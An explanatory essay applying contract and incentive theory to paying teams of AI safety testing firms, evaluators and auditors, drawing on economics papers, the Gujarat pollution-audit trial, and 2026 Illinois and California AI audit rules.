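A firm that receives number 1 knows that it comes first, and its bonus of 8 is enough to make it careful whatever the others do. A firm with number 2 is equally likely to be in a group with number 1, who is sure to be careful, or to have the lowest number in its group. Its care therefore adds at least 3/16 on average, and a bonus of 5.33 is enough. A firm with number 3 can count on anyone holding 1 or 2 to be careful, and the same reasoning applies to each higher number. From 3 to 100, a firm is equally likely to have the lowest, middle or highest number in its group, where its care adds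 at least 1/8, 1/4 or 1/2 respectively. The average is 7/24, so the firm needs a bonus of 24/7, or about 3.43. Firms with numbers 101 and 102 need even less. The expected total is 10.34, compared with 14 for public bonuses, and full care is still the only equilibrium.

Uncertainty saves money because the bonus a firm needs rises steeply as the firm becomes more pessimistic. A firm that knows its place needs a bonus of 8, 4 or 2, an average of 4.67. A firm that doesn't know its place responds to the average effect of its care and needs only 3.43. In effect, each firm reassures the others a little, whereas under public contracts the barrier firm has to reassure everyone.

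With more starting numbers, the expected total falls towards 72/7, or about 10.29. Halac and colleagues prove that no secret scheme that guarantees full care can cost less than this limit. The developer can get as close to the limit as it likes but can't reach it, because a few numbers must always carry the larger bonuses that start the chain. They also prove that schemes whose cost approaches the limit must pay each firm close to 3.43 almost all the time. Equal treatment is therefore the cheapest policy here, whether or not the developer cares about fairness. But after the cost of their work, the three firms together earn about 7.3 instead of 11.

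Secrecy also makes pay less sensitive to small differences. In a smaller version with two parts and two firms, careful work costs one firm 1 and the other 2. With public contracts, the cheapest guaranteed scheme pays each firm 4, so the low-cost firm keeps 3 after costs and the high-cost firm keeps 2. With secret offers, the bonuses approach 3.22 for the low-cost firm and 4.55 for the high-cost firm, a total of 7.77 instead of 8. The high-cost firm gets the larger bonus, but the low-cost firm still gets more relative to its cost. In this version, secrecy stops saving money once one firm's cost is four times the other's, because the developer's best option is then to tell both firms that the cheaper one comes first.

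Secrecy does not help when efforts overlap, as in the joint search for a flaw, because the bonuses that make full care an equilibrium already rule out neglect. Halac and colleagues show that when success comes in degrees, it may be better to give contributors some information about their rank than none.

### Paying experts to stand aside

A developer may not know which parts need work. In *Pay to Quit*, a draft marked "Preliminary and Incomplete", Park and Sohn (2026) consider experts who each know privately whether their own part is faulty. The principal can see who joins the repair effort and whether the project succeeds, but not who does repairs.

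Suppose each part of the test environment has an even chance of being sound already, and a faulty part that nobody repairs still holds up half the time. If the developer pays only firms that take part, every firm will take part, including those with nothing to fix and those that intend to do nothing. The developer then learns nothing from who takes part and is back to bonuses of 8, 4 and 2.

Park and Sohn's contract reverses the usual reward by paying a firm a slightly higher bonus after a success if it stood aside than if it participated. A firm whose part is already sound will stand aside because it gets more money for the same result. A firm that has a faulty part and doesn't intend to repair it will also stand aside, since pretending to work would only lower its bonus. Any firm that still participates must therefore be making a real repair.

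The developer can use this information to set lower bonuses. The monitoring firm gets about 2 in every case. The keys firm gets 2 if the monitoring firm takes part and 4 if it doesn't. The barrier firm gets 2 if both others take part, 4 if one does and 8 if neither does. The average bonuses are 2, 3 and 4.5, so the expected total is 9.5 instead of 14. Bonuses rise when other firms don't take part because those firms' parts may be sound, or the firms may have left faults alone. Park and Sohn want a contract that works even if a firm suspects that the others left faults alone.

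This leads to an odd result. The better the condition of the parts, the more the developer has to pay:

| Chance that a part is already sound | Expected total, pay-to-quit | Total if only participants are paid |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.62 | 14 |
| 50% | 9.50 | 14 |
| 90% | 13.02 | 14 |

When most parts are sound, most firms don't take part, and the few that do get little reassurance from the rest. Park and Sohn's rule for ordering the experts follows from the same reasoning. It puts first those who are cheap to motivate, whose parts would do great damage if they failed, and who are likely not to take part, because an expert who often doesn't take part raises the bonuses of everyone ranked earlier.

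The cost exceeds 6 only because the contract must work under any suspicion. Park and Sohn argue that the developer could get down to 6 if all the experts held exactly the same beliefs about the parts, but that a small disagreement would bring neglect back. Their main model assumes that a careless intervention does no harm. If careless tampering can break a sound part, firms that take part still have to work to keep it sound, and the developer can separate them in the ordinary way, with a higher bonus for taking part. The firms everybody can rely on are then those that stand aside. Changing a live network barrier may well carry this risk of breaking a sound part.

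Outsiders will also be suspicious of a safety contractor that earns more by declaring that nothing needs repair. The contractor's only incentive to be honest is the bonus it would lose if the test proved unsafe, so the scheme works only as well as the developer can recognise an unsafe test.

### Choosing whom to pay

So far the developer has wanted all three firms to work, but it could also pay only some of them. Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan posed this problem in *Combinatorial Agency* (2006). According to *Combinatorial Contracts Beyond Gross Substitutes* (2023), each team member in that paper decides whether to make an effort, and the outcome depends on which members do. Later work by Babaioff and colleagues added free-riding and contributors who choose their effort at random, according to *Combinatorial Contracts* (2021).

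For any group the principal might choose, each member's bonus must equal its cost divided by what its effort adds to that of the rest of the group. The principal then compares groups by the value of the result minus the expected bonuses. In the test environment, if the developer trusts the three firms to settle on the good equilibrium, it should motivate all of them when a safe test is worth more than about 6.9 to it, and none otherwise.

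The result is very different when the firms' work overlaps. In the joint search for a flaw, one firm needs a bonus of 2, two firms need 4 each, and three need 8 each. The developer pays only when the report contains the flaw, so its expected total payments are 1, 6 and 21 respectively.

| Careful firms | Chance of finding the flaw | Expected bonuses | Best for the developer if the find is worth |
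|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 to 20 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 6 | 20 to 120 |
| 3 | 7/8 | 21 | more than 120 |

If the developer could observe effort and cover its cost, it would add the second firm once the find was worth 4 and the third once it was worth 8. With hidden effort and a joint reward, it waits until the find is worth 20 to add the second and 120 to add the third. A developer in this position will buy fewer independent searches than would be efficient, even if it has all the money it needs.

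The number of possible groups doubles with each added candidate. Four assessors, the number OpenAI engaged, can form 16 groups, few enough to compare by hand, but 30 specialists can form more than a billion. *Multi-Agent Contracts* (2022) treats the choice as an optimisation problem and looks for methods that come close to the best contract in reasonable time. *Combinatorial Contract Design* (2025), a survey, describes such a method, which gives each candidate an artificial price that grows with the square root of the candidate's cost. It then picks the group whose value exceeds its total price by the most and trims that group to keep the bonuses affordable. This guarantees the principal a fixed fraction of the best possible profit, however many candidates there are.

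That fraction can be modest. For overlapping work, the method in *Settling the Complexity Landscape of Multi-Agent Contracts with Binary Actions* (2026) secures at least about 30% of the best profit. *Online Multi-Agent Contracts* (2026) covers candidates who arrive one at a time. The principal offers each candidate twice what it would need to offer if that candidate were the last hire. Some hires may still shirk, but they account for at most half of what all the hires could produce together. *BROCADE* (2026) adds several principals, who pay the team through a broker.

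These guarantees are of limited use for safety work. They cover overlapping contributions and some broader classes in which a combined group never achieves more than its parts would separately. The test environment falls outside these classes because three careful firms succeed with certainty, while the success probabilities of one firm (1/4) and two firms (1/2) add up to only 3/4. The methods also assume that the principal can find out any group's probability of success. A developer choosing among testing firms has to guess these probabilities, and errors in its guesses could easily matter more than the choice of algorithm.

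### Resentment, leaks and unverifiable promises

In Winter's scheme, the monitoring firm earns 1 and the barrier firm earns 7 for identical work, and the theory assumes that the monitoring firm doesn't mind. *Treating Equals Unequally* (Goerg, Kube and Zultan, 2010) tested this in the laboratory by varying both the reward schemes and how individual efforts combined. It found that unequal rewards could increase productivity by making it easier for a team to coordinate, and that the effect depended strongly on exactly how the efforts combined. This supports Winter's reasoning and his condition. It is weaker evidence about resentment among professional firms, which may work together for years and can take offence at a contract before any work begins.

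A rough calculation suggests how much resentment could add to the bonuses. Suppose that, after a success, each firm feels a loss of half a unit for every unit by which another firm's bonus exceeds its own. The barrier firm still needs 8, but the keys firm now needs 5.33 and the monitoring firm 4.33, so the total rises from 14 to about 17.7. As resentment grows, the bonuses approach 8 each and the total approaches 24. Unequal pay remains cheaper than equal public pay at every level of resentment, but its advantage shrinks, and the calculation leaves out firms that refuse to sign.

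Secret offers avoid this resentment because the bonuses are almost always equal, but they are vulnerable to leaks. If three firms compare contracts and find that each has been promised 3.43, they learn that no offer is large enough to make a firm careful when the others are not. Full care is still an equilibrium, but so is general neglect, so the developer can no longer guarantee that the firms will be careful. Halac and colleagues show that deliberate disclosure is just as harmful. If contributors can prove their terms to each other, there is an equilibrium in which they all do so, because the others would assume the worst about anyone who stayed silent. The principal then does no better than with public contracts. Halac and colleagues suggest that this is one reason many American employers forbid staff to discuss their pay.

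Bonuses to testing firms would be hard to keep secret. METR bargained for the right to publish, and the public judges evaluators partly by who pays them, so secret bonuses would invite the same distrust as undisclosed funding. A rule requiring developers to publish their payments would improve accountability, but where contributors' efforts reinforce one another, it would also make unequal pay the cheapest way to guarantee careful work.

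The lottery also requires the firms to believe a promise they cannot check. If the developer draws starting number 1, it owes bonuses of 8, 5.33 and 3.43. It could save about 6.5 by replacing them with three ordinary offers without any of the firms noticing. A firm should expect the bonus of 8 only once in 300 contracts, so it would learn little, even from long experience, about whether the draws were honest. Yet every other firm's willingness to work for 3.43 depends on that rare bonus being real. Halac and colleagues assume that the principal can commit to the scheme. In practice, an outside party would probably have to make the draw and hold the sealed contracts, and the firms would have to trust that party with both the money and the secret.

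### Hiring several testing firms

A developer should first determine whether its contractors' efforts reinforce each other or overlap. Firms that search the same model for the same flaws overlap, so the developer should offer similar firms equal public bonuses and limit how many it pays for a shared result. If each firm secures a different part of a test environment, their efforts reinforce each other. The developer then has more options, including two further ones in Winter's slides that cost less than any of the simultaneous schemes.

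One option is to have the firms work in sequence, each seeing whether the earlier ones were careful. Suppose the monitoring firm works last for a bonus of 2. It will be careful only if both others were. The keys firm works second and knows that if it is careless, the monitoring firm will be too, and the chance of a safe test will fall from 1 to 1/4. A bonus of 1.33 is therefore enough to keep it careful. The barrier firm works first. If it were careless, both others would be too, and the chance would fall to 1/8, so it needs a bonus of only 1.14.

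The other option is to give all three parts to one firm. Taking care on all three costs the firm 3 in total and raises the chance of a safe test from 1/8 to 1, so a single bonus of 3.43 makes full care its best choice. Another firm's carelessness can't discourage it, because it does all the work itself.

| Arrangement for the test environment | Bonuses for a safe test | Total | What the developer relies on |
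|---|---|---|---|
| Equal and public, small | 2, 2, 2 | 6 | Firms that trust one another |
| Equal and public, large | 8, 8, 8 | 24 | Only the money |
| Unequal and public | 8, 4, 2 | 14 | Firms that accept unequal pay |
| Secret lottery | Nearly always 3.43 each | About 10.3 | Secrecy and an honest draw |
| Work in sequence | 1.14, 1.33, 2 | About 4.5 | Firms that can judge earlier work |
| One firm for all parts | 3.43 | 3.43 | One firm with all the skills |

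The last two arrangements cost less, but they have drawbacks for safety work. Working in sequence takes time, and it helps only if the monitoring firm can tell a carefully built barrier from a careless one, which the developer itself often can't do. A single firm may have the same blind spot across all three parts, whereas the example assumes that parts fail independently. A developer may reasonably pay more to have different people look at different parts.

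The totals in the table also assume that the developer can tell whether the test was safe. If it can observe only accidents, and one unsafe test in a hundred causes one, all the bonuses become a hundred times larger. The unequal scheme would then pay 800, 400 and 200, and even the single firm would need 343. Checking directly how well each contributor did its part would probably be cheaper.

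## Measuring what each contributor did, and paying those who check

If a developer can see only whether a test ended in an accident, it must offer the firm that builds the network barrier a bonus of 200 to make careful work, which costs the firm 1, worthwhile. Even a rough inspection of the barrier greatly reduces the bonus needed. Suppose an inspector passes a sound barrier nine times in ten and an unsound one three times in ten. A careful firm, whose barrier is always sound, passes with probability 0.9. A careless firm, whose barrier is sound half the time, passes with probability 0.6. Careful work therefore raises the chance of passing by 0.3, so a bonus of 3.33 for passing is enough to cover its cost.

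Measures like this can backfire because people put their effort into whatever the measure counts. Someone also has to inspect the work, and that person may have reasons to overlook problems.

### What should count towards pay

Under the *informativeness principle*, which Bengt Holmstrom set out in *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979), a measure should affect pay if it reveals something about the agent's effort that the other measures in the contract do not.

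The accident record adds information because an unsound barrier can pass inspection, and a later accident is a sign that this happened. If the firm gets its bonus only when the barrier passes and no accident follows, the bonus can fall from 3.33 to 3.32. If the inspection were perfect, the record would add nothing, because the firm's care affects accidents only through the soundness of its barrier. The principle establishes only whether a measure has any value, and here the value is so small that it might not cover the cost of keeping the record.

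A measure can help set an agent's pay even if the agent can't influence it. For the same effort, a firm that searches a model for flaws will find more of them in a badly flawed model. A second firm's count on the same model shows how flawed the model was, so the developer should pay the first firm more for a given count when the second found little. Suppose the first firm's count has a variance of 5, of which 4 comes from the model and 1 from the firm's own luck, and the second firm's count varies in the same way. Subtracting 0.8 times the second count from the first cuts the variance from 5 to 1.8.

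Correcting for the model lets the developer offer a stronger incentive. Suppose an effort of *e* adds *e* findings at a cost of *e*²/2, each finding is worth 1, and the firm values an uncertain payment at its average minus half its variance. The best bonus per finding is then 1/(1 + *v*), where *v* is the variance of the measured number of findings. The correction raises this bonus from 0.17 to 0.36.

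### When a bonus on findings does harm

Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed how measuring one task well can make the whole job worse. For example, a tester might divide one unit of time between findings and thoroughness, but the developer can count only the findings. Thoroughness might mean working out why a model gave a strange answer, or trying an attack that will probably fail. If the tester spends *t* on findings, the work is worth 4*t*(1 − *t*) to the developer, so an equal split is best and is worth 1.

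The tester also thinks an equal split is right, and departing from it causes the tester professional discomfort of (*t* − 1/2)². If the developer pays a bonus of *b* per unit of time spent on findings, the tester chooses *t* = 1/2 + *b*/2.

| Bonus on findings | Time on findings | Time on thoroughness | Value of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
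| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

As the bonus rises, the developer pays more and counts more findings but gets less useful work, so a fixed fee with no bonus is best.

That conclusion assumes that the tester will work the full unit of time for a fixed fee. If the tester works only 0.8 of it, split equally, the work is worth 0.64. A bonus of 0.5 would then be better if it brought the tester back to full time, since even the distorted split is worth 0.75. Flat pay is better if the tester would work more than about 0.87 of the unit without a bonus. It therefore suits people who care about the work for its own sake, and is riskier with a firm that won the contract with the lowest bid.

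Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggested dividing jobs by how easy they are to measure. A developer could pay one firm per finding for routine scanning and pay another a fixed fee for open-ended investigation. The payment per finding then wouldn't draw time away from thorough investigation.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions for AI models, shows what can happen when organisers can measure only one side of quality. Its organisers, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, offered question writers a prize pool of $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Writers whose questions got in could also become co-authors of the paper. Nearly 1,000 people contributed.

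A question went to human review only if leading models failed to answer it. The organisers could test this automatically, but checking the writer's own answer took an expert's time. Reviewers did not have to verify a writer's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes.

A question with a wrong answer key is more likely to pass a filter that keeps only questions the models fail, even when every writer is honest. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have wrong keys and the models are always marked wrong on these, while they fail 15% of the sound questions. Then 26% of the questions that pass the filter will have wrong keys, and the reviewers have to catch them.

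They evidently missed many. FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for science, estimated in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam Chemistry/Biology Answers Are Likely Wrong* (2025) that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers. After having experts recheck these subjects, the organisers put the rate of disagreement at about 18%. Experts sometimes dispute correct answers, so neither figure is exactly an error rate, and other subjects may have had fewer errors.

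### Rankings and sabotage

A developer can also reduce the effect of shared luck by ranking contributors against each other, since a difficult model is difficult for all of them. In Nalbantian and Schotter's laboratory study, rewards for relative performance did better than group targets. Outside the laboratory, though, contributors can often improve their rank by holding back their rivals, a problem Edward Lazear analysed in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (1989).

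Suppose two firms test parts of the same system, and the firm with the higher output earns a prize. Each unit by which a firm leads adds 1/4 to its probability of winning. An effort of *e* adds *e* to a firm's own output and costs *e*²/2. A firm can also lower its rival's output by *s*, perhaps by keeping quiet about a bug in software they both use, at a cost of *s*².

Without sabotage, a prize of 4 would produce the efficient effort of 1 and a surplus of 0.5 per firm. With sabotage, the same prize leads each firm to work at 1 and destroy 0.5 of the other's output. Each firm then produces a net 0.5 at a cost of 0.75, so the developer would do better to hire neither. The best prize falls to 4/3, and the surplus to 0.08 per firm. Lazear concluded that employers should pay people more equally when they can harm one another's work.

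Safety contractors who sabotage each other would usually do it by withholding information, such as a useful attack or a warning that a test is faulty. The developer could hardly tell whether a firm was doing this deliberately or was just busy. Rankings are safer for contributors who work on separate systems and have nothing to gain from each other's help.

### Prizes and bounties

A bounty for a safety flaw pays whoever finds it and requires no information about effort. It can save a lot of money when contributors' work overlaps. In the earlier example, three firms each pay 1 for an even chance of finding the same flaw. The developer could replace their joint reward with a single bounty for the finder, drawing lots if several firms find the flaw.

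| Firms searching | Bounty needed | Expected cost of the bounty | Expected cost of joint rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 3.43 | 3 | 21 |

The bounty costs the developer no more on average than the search. The developer will therefore hire another firm whenever that firm's search is worth its cost, whereas joint rewards would lead it to hire too few firms.

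These savings depend on choosing the right bounty and limiting the number of searchers. If the flaw is worth 8 and the developer offers the full 8 to anyone who finds it, seven firms can expect to cover their costs. Three would have been enough, because each firm after the third adds less expected value than its search costs. The extra firms join because each might collect a bounty that another would otherwise have won.

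Bounties work best when success is easy to recognise. In its *Agent Bio Bug Bounty Call* (2025), OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first researcher who could get ChatGPT agent to answer ten restricted biology questions with one universal jailbreak, a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards. Success is easy to judge here because the prompt either works or doesn't. But a bounty pays nothing for a careful search that finds no flaw, even though a developer deciding whether to release a model needs that result just as much. Researchers may also delay reporting a flaw if they expect the reward to rise.

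### Dividing credit for a shared finding

Some findings are the joint work of several contributors. Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the value of joint work in *A Value for n-Person Games* (1953). In his method, contributors join one at a time, and each is credited with the value it adds when it joins. A contributor's *Shapley value* is its average credit over all possible orders of joining.

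Suppose one person builds a testing tool, a second uses it to search a model, and a third verifies the findings. The tool and the verification are worth nothing without the search. The search is worth 2 alone, 8 with the tool, 6 with the verification, and 12 with both.

| Order of joining | Tool builder | Searcher | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool builder, searcher, verifier | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Tool builder, verifier, searcher | 0 | 12 | 0 |
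| Searcher, tool builder, verifier | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Searcher, verifier, tool builder | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Verifier, tool builder, searcher | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Verifier, searcher, tool builder | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Average | 3 | 7 | 2 |

The searcher gets 7, the tool builder 3 and the verifier 2. The shares add up to the full 12, and two people who added the same amounts would get the same share. Equal co-authorship, by contrast, gives everyone the same credit however much they added.

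Fair credit does not necessarily produce enough effort. Suppose verification raises the value of the work from 8 to 12 and costs the verifier 3. It is worth doing, but the verifier won't do it for a share of 2. This is the problem Holmstrom identified with dividing a fixed total. Calculating fair shares also requires a value for every possible group, including groups that never worked together. Three colleagues might agree on rough figures, but rival firms would have strong reasons to dispute them.

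### Paying auditors in Gujarat

All these schemes need someone to judge the work, whether by inspecting a barrier or confirming a flaw. Alchian and Demsetz gave their monitor whatever was left after paying the team, but an outside inspector normally works for a fee. Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, models supervisors who are as self-interested as the agents they watch. In this model, supervision strengthens the agents' incentives, but the designer must also pay the supervisor enough to look carefully. The paper is theoretical and does not test whether real AI supervisors behave this way.

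The best evidence about paying checkers comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. Even so, plants could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, well below the cost of taking the measurements.

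*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial, run with the regulator, that covered 473 plants. About half the plants, chosen at random, moved to a new system. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditors 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

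Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit. For particulate matter, a form of air pollution, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit when 59% actually did, according to *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that supported the trial. They reported that nearly three-quarters of plants were just below the limit, when only 19% were. A plant that narrowly complies probably attracts less attention than one with an implausibly clean result.

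The new system made auditors 80% less likely to report false compliance. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully at plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from better auditors. Average pollution at plants under the new system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because Gujarat's regulator reserves its harshest penalties, such as closure, for plants far above the limit.

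The researchers introduced the changes as one package, so they cannot tell how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor chosen by lot can still collect the fee without measuring anything if nobody repeats the readings. Repeating the readings helps little if plants choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in business. And an auditor whose fee doesn't cover the measurements will probably skip them.

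The accuracy bonus almost certainly wasn't the auditors' only incentive. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per audit, while the highest and lowest rates of pay differed by only 17,500. Auditors probably also took more care because they feared losing their certification or their place in the scheme. The researchers do find evidence that the bonus improved reporting further, but it comes from outside the randomised comparison.

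In 2015, Gujarat began requiring that auditors be assigned to plants at random across the state. J-PAL describes software that makes the assignments so that neither auditors nor officials can influence them. The plants still pay for the audits, but at a fixed price.

J-PAL thinks it is reasonable to expect similar reforms to produce similar results in other audit markets. Duflo and her colleagues are more cautious, noting that their findings may not apply to other sectors. AI safety differs in at least one important way. A second team can visit a plant ten days later and measure the same pollutants with the same equipment, but two competent evaluators may test a model in different ways and reach different conclusions. A developer or regulator could still have a random sample of an evaluator's tests rerun from its records. This would expose invented or careless results, but not a failure to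 think of the right test.

### Cash or shares for risk evaluators

Many people who assess an AI model's risks work for the company that built it. *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that these employees receive much of their pay in company shares, which would probably lose value if the company stopped building and releasing models. An evaluator who holds $2 million in shares would lose $100,000 if a warning led to a delay that lowered the share price by 5%. The post proposes paying evaluators in cash instead.

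The main objection to paying evaluators in cash instead of shares is that colleagues and executives may take a warning more seriously when the evaluator loses money by giving it. But that loss also discourages evaluators from speaking up, so a company that relies on it will miss some warnings it needs. The post replies that a company should act on the estimate of the risk, ideally under rules it has set in advance, and not on how much the estimate cost the evaluator. The objector also favours cash and agrees with this reply in principle, but doubts that companies will manage to follow it.

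Another commenter on *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* estimates that mid-level technical staff at large AI companies earn $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in shares, so replacing the shares of a thousand of them with cash would take roughly $600 million a year. A reply points out that only a small fraction of staff work on evaluations. Paying only evaluators in cash would mean the company had to define who counts as one, and people would find it harder to move in and out of the role. One participant would prefer to take profit-linked shares away from all technical and policy staff, since researchers outside the evaluation team can also notice a danger and act on it.

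Several commenters propose alternatives to cash and ordinary shares. One suggests paying evaluators nothing until events prove them right, then awarding a huge prize. A second commenter objects that this would exclude good evaluators who have no other income. The rest would be easier to influence because they would need money. Another proposal is shares that pay out only if AI turns out to be safe and hugely beneficial. These would restore the personal stake in the future that a cash salary lacks, but someone would have to decide when AI had met that condition.

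Paying evaluators in cash removes only one of their conflicts of interest, because they still depend on their employer for promotion and for their jobs. The case for cash is therefore strongest when the company also protects evaluators who deliver bad news. The discussion offers arguments rather than evidence, and nobody in it compares the warnings evaluators give under different kinds of pay.

### Who hires the auditor in Illinois and California

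Outside auditors don't hold the company's shares, but they may want to be hired again. Two American states passed rules for them in 2026. One of them, Illinois, became the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires yearly audits of developers with annual revenue above $500 million and models above a certain computing threshold. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the act, including whether it follows its own published safety framework.

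The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the audit's results may not affect whether or how much the auditor is paid. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for its work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, although the developer may restrict copying and note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

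California's law regulates AI auditors but doesn't require audits. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or conduct an audit of an AI system's compliance with state law from January 2029 without registering with the state. An auditor may not have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, though a reasonable fee for the audit doesn't count as such an interest. It may not review its own work, or assign anyone who had a material role at the client in the subject of the audit within the previous 12 months. Individual auditors may not seek a job with the client during the audit. An earlier version also barred them from taking one for 12 months afterwards, but the final version does not.

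| | Gujarat before the trial | Gujarat trial | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Random draw | The developer | No rule |
| Source of the fee | The plant | Central pool | The developer | No rule; reasonable fees allowed |
| Can pay depend on the findings? | Yes, in practice | Only on their accuracy | No | No specific rule |
| Repeat checks | Very few | 20% of readings | None in the audit rules | None; the state may investigate complaints |

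Illinois prevents a developer from paying less for an unfavourable report, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the following year. Suppose an auditor earns the same profit from a client each year and normally has a 10% chance of losing that client in any year. Keeping the client is then worth ten years' profit on average. If a critical report raises the chance of losing the client that year to 50%, it costs the auditor four years' profit on average, even though the fee for the report is safe.

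Both states have measures that could counter this pressure. In Illinois, the lead auditor must sign the report, which also lists the personnel and describes any conflicts of interest, so covering up problems could damage the reputations of those named. California can remove an auditor from its register for misconduct and protects employees who report it. Gujarat also threatened to decertify dishonest auditors, but the threat had little effect until someone regularly repeated their measurements.

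A state could copy more of the Gujarat trial by drawing auditors by lot from a register like California's and charging developers a fixed fee. Random assignment needs a reasonable number of qualified firms, and 42 audit firms took part in the trial's first year. OpenAI has only four outside assessors, and it shares one of them, METR, with Anthropic. With so few candidates, a developer could guess who might audit it and try to win their favour before the draw.

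## Side arrangements among contributors: mutual help and collusion

Economists use the term *side arrangement*, or side contract, for a deal that some of the parties to an agreement make among themselves, outside that agreement. An auditor who softens a report in the hope of further work has such an understanding with the client, though it appears in no contract. Some side arrangements are bribes, but others are useful, such as a promise by two contractors to check each other's work. All of them matter to the developer, because it set its bonuses assuming that each contributor would respond to them separately.

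### Two contractors who slow down together

In the earlier example, two firms search the same model for flaws. To correct for how flawed the model is, the developer subtracts 0.8 times the other firm's count from each firm's own and pays 0.36 for each remaining finding. If the firms act independently, each chooses an effort of 0.36. But each finding also lowers the other firm's pay by 0.29, so the two firms together gain only 0.07 from it. If they agree on the effort that suits them both, each cuts its effort to 0.07. If the developer instead subtracts the other firm's full count, both firms can stop work and lose nothing.

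The developer will find this hard to detect, because it would also expect two low counts from a model with few flaws. It could therefore mistake low counts caused by a deal to go slow for evidence that the model is safer.

Once the firms have agreed to go slow, though, each can earn more by secretly working harder than the other. The deal will hold only if they can see each other's effort or have another reason to keep their word, such as the prospect of future business together.

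### An outside claimant who gains from failure

The party that pays can also collude with a contributor. In the earlier scheme with an outside claimant, full marginal pay and a fee of 2, the claimant gains 2 when one of the three contributors stops. That contributor loses only 0.5, because its pay falls by 1 but it saves effort worth 0.5. Any bribe between 0.5 and 2 therefore leaves both better off, while the other two contributors lose 1 each.

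The claimant can also bribe all three contributors to stop work, through separate, secret deals. Stopping costs a contributor 0.5 whatever the others do, so each accepts an offer of slightly more than 0.5, and output falls to zero. The claimant keeps 6 in fees and pays about 1.5 in bribes, while each contributor loses about 1.5 instead of gaining 0.5. Contributors who foresee this will refuse to pay the fee.

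An outside claimant would save a firm the cost of supervising its workers, yet active supervision is much more common. Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, argued that this is because the claimant is also tempted to cheat, which can make the efficient equilibrium not credible. Gaynor (1989), in *The presence of moral hazard in budget breaking*, worked out when the claimant is able to cheat and designed a way of paying the claimant that removes the incentive.

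The bribe also works only if the other two contributors are not part of the deal. When one contributor stops, all three together lose 2.5, which is more than the claimant gains. If all four parties could bargain together, the contributors could outbid the claimant.

A developer that offers its contractors a group bonus has a similar incentive to pay one of them to fall short. Suppose it promises each of three contractors 0.6 if their joint output reaches 3. It could pay one of them a little over 0.6 to deliver slightly less than its share. The developer would then owe no bonuses, save almost 1.2 and still receive nearly all of the work. It has less reason to do this when even a small shortfall would leave its own systems exposed.

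### When contributors can watch one another

Side deals can also produce work that the main contract does not reward. Suppose the developer pays the monitoring firm 2 if its part of the test environment proves sound, but because of a technical problem, even careful work produces a sound part only eight times in ten. The barrier firm could solve the problem at a cost of 0.1, but its own bonus does not depend on the monitoring. Solving it would raise the monitoring firm's expected bonus by 0.4, so both firms gain if the monitoring firm pays the barrier firm between 0.1 and 0.4 to do so, and the developer gets a part that is certain to be sound.

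The developer could instead reward such help directly. In *Incentives to Help in Multi-Agent Situations* (1991), Hideshi Itoh found that a principal will want either a clear division of labour or substantial teamwork, but not a small amount of help.

Contributors who see each other's work can also hold each other to it. Suppose the three firms that secure the test environment can observe one another's effort and sign binding agreements about it. They will then choose the effort levels that are best for the three of them together, as a single firm doing the whole job would. The total bonus can therefore fall from 6 to 3.43, the amount for a single firm, while three firms still examine the environment.

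If the firms divide the 3.43 equally, each receives 1.14, which alone is too little to keep any of them careful. They can solve this by agreeing that a careless firm will pay the other two a penalty. With a penalty of 0.86, care is the best choice for each firm whatever the others do, so the agreement also rules out the outcome in which all three are careless. The saving is even larger in the joint search for a hidden flaw, where the total bonus falls from 24 to 8.

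All of this requires the firms to see each other's effort. Itoh (1990) proved in *Coalitions, incentives, and risk sharing* that if they cannot, the payments they arrange between themselves never make the principal better off. Firms that dislike risk will use such payments to insure one another, which weakens their incentive to work.

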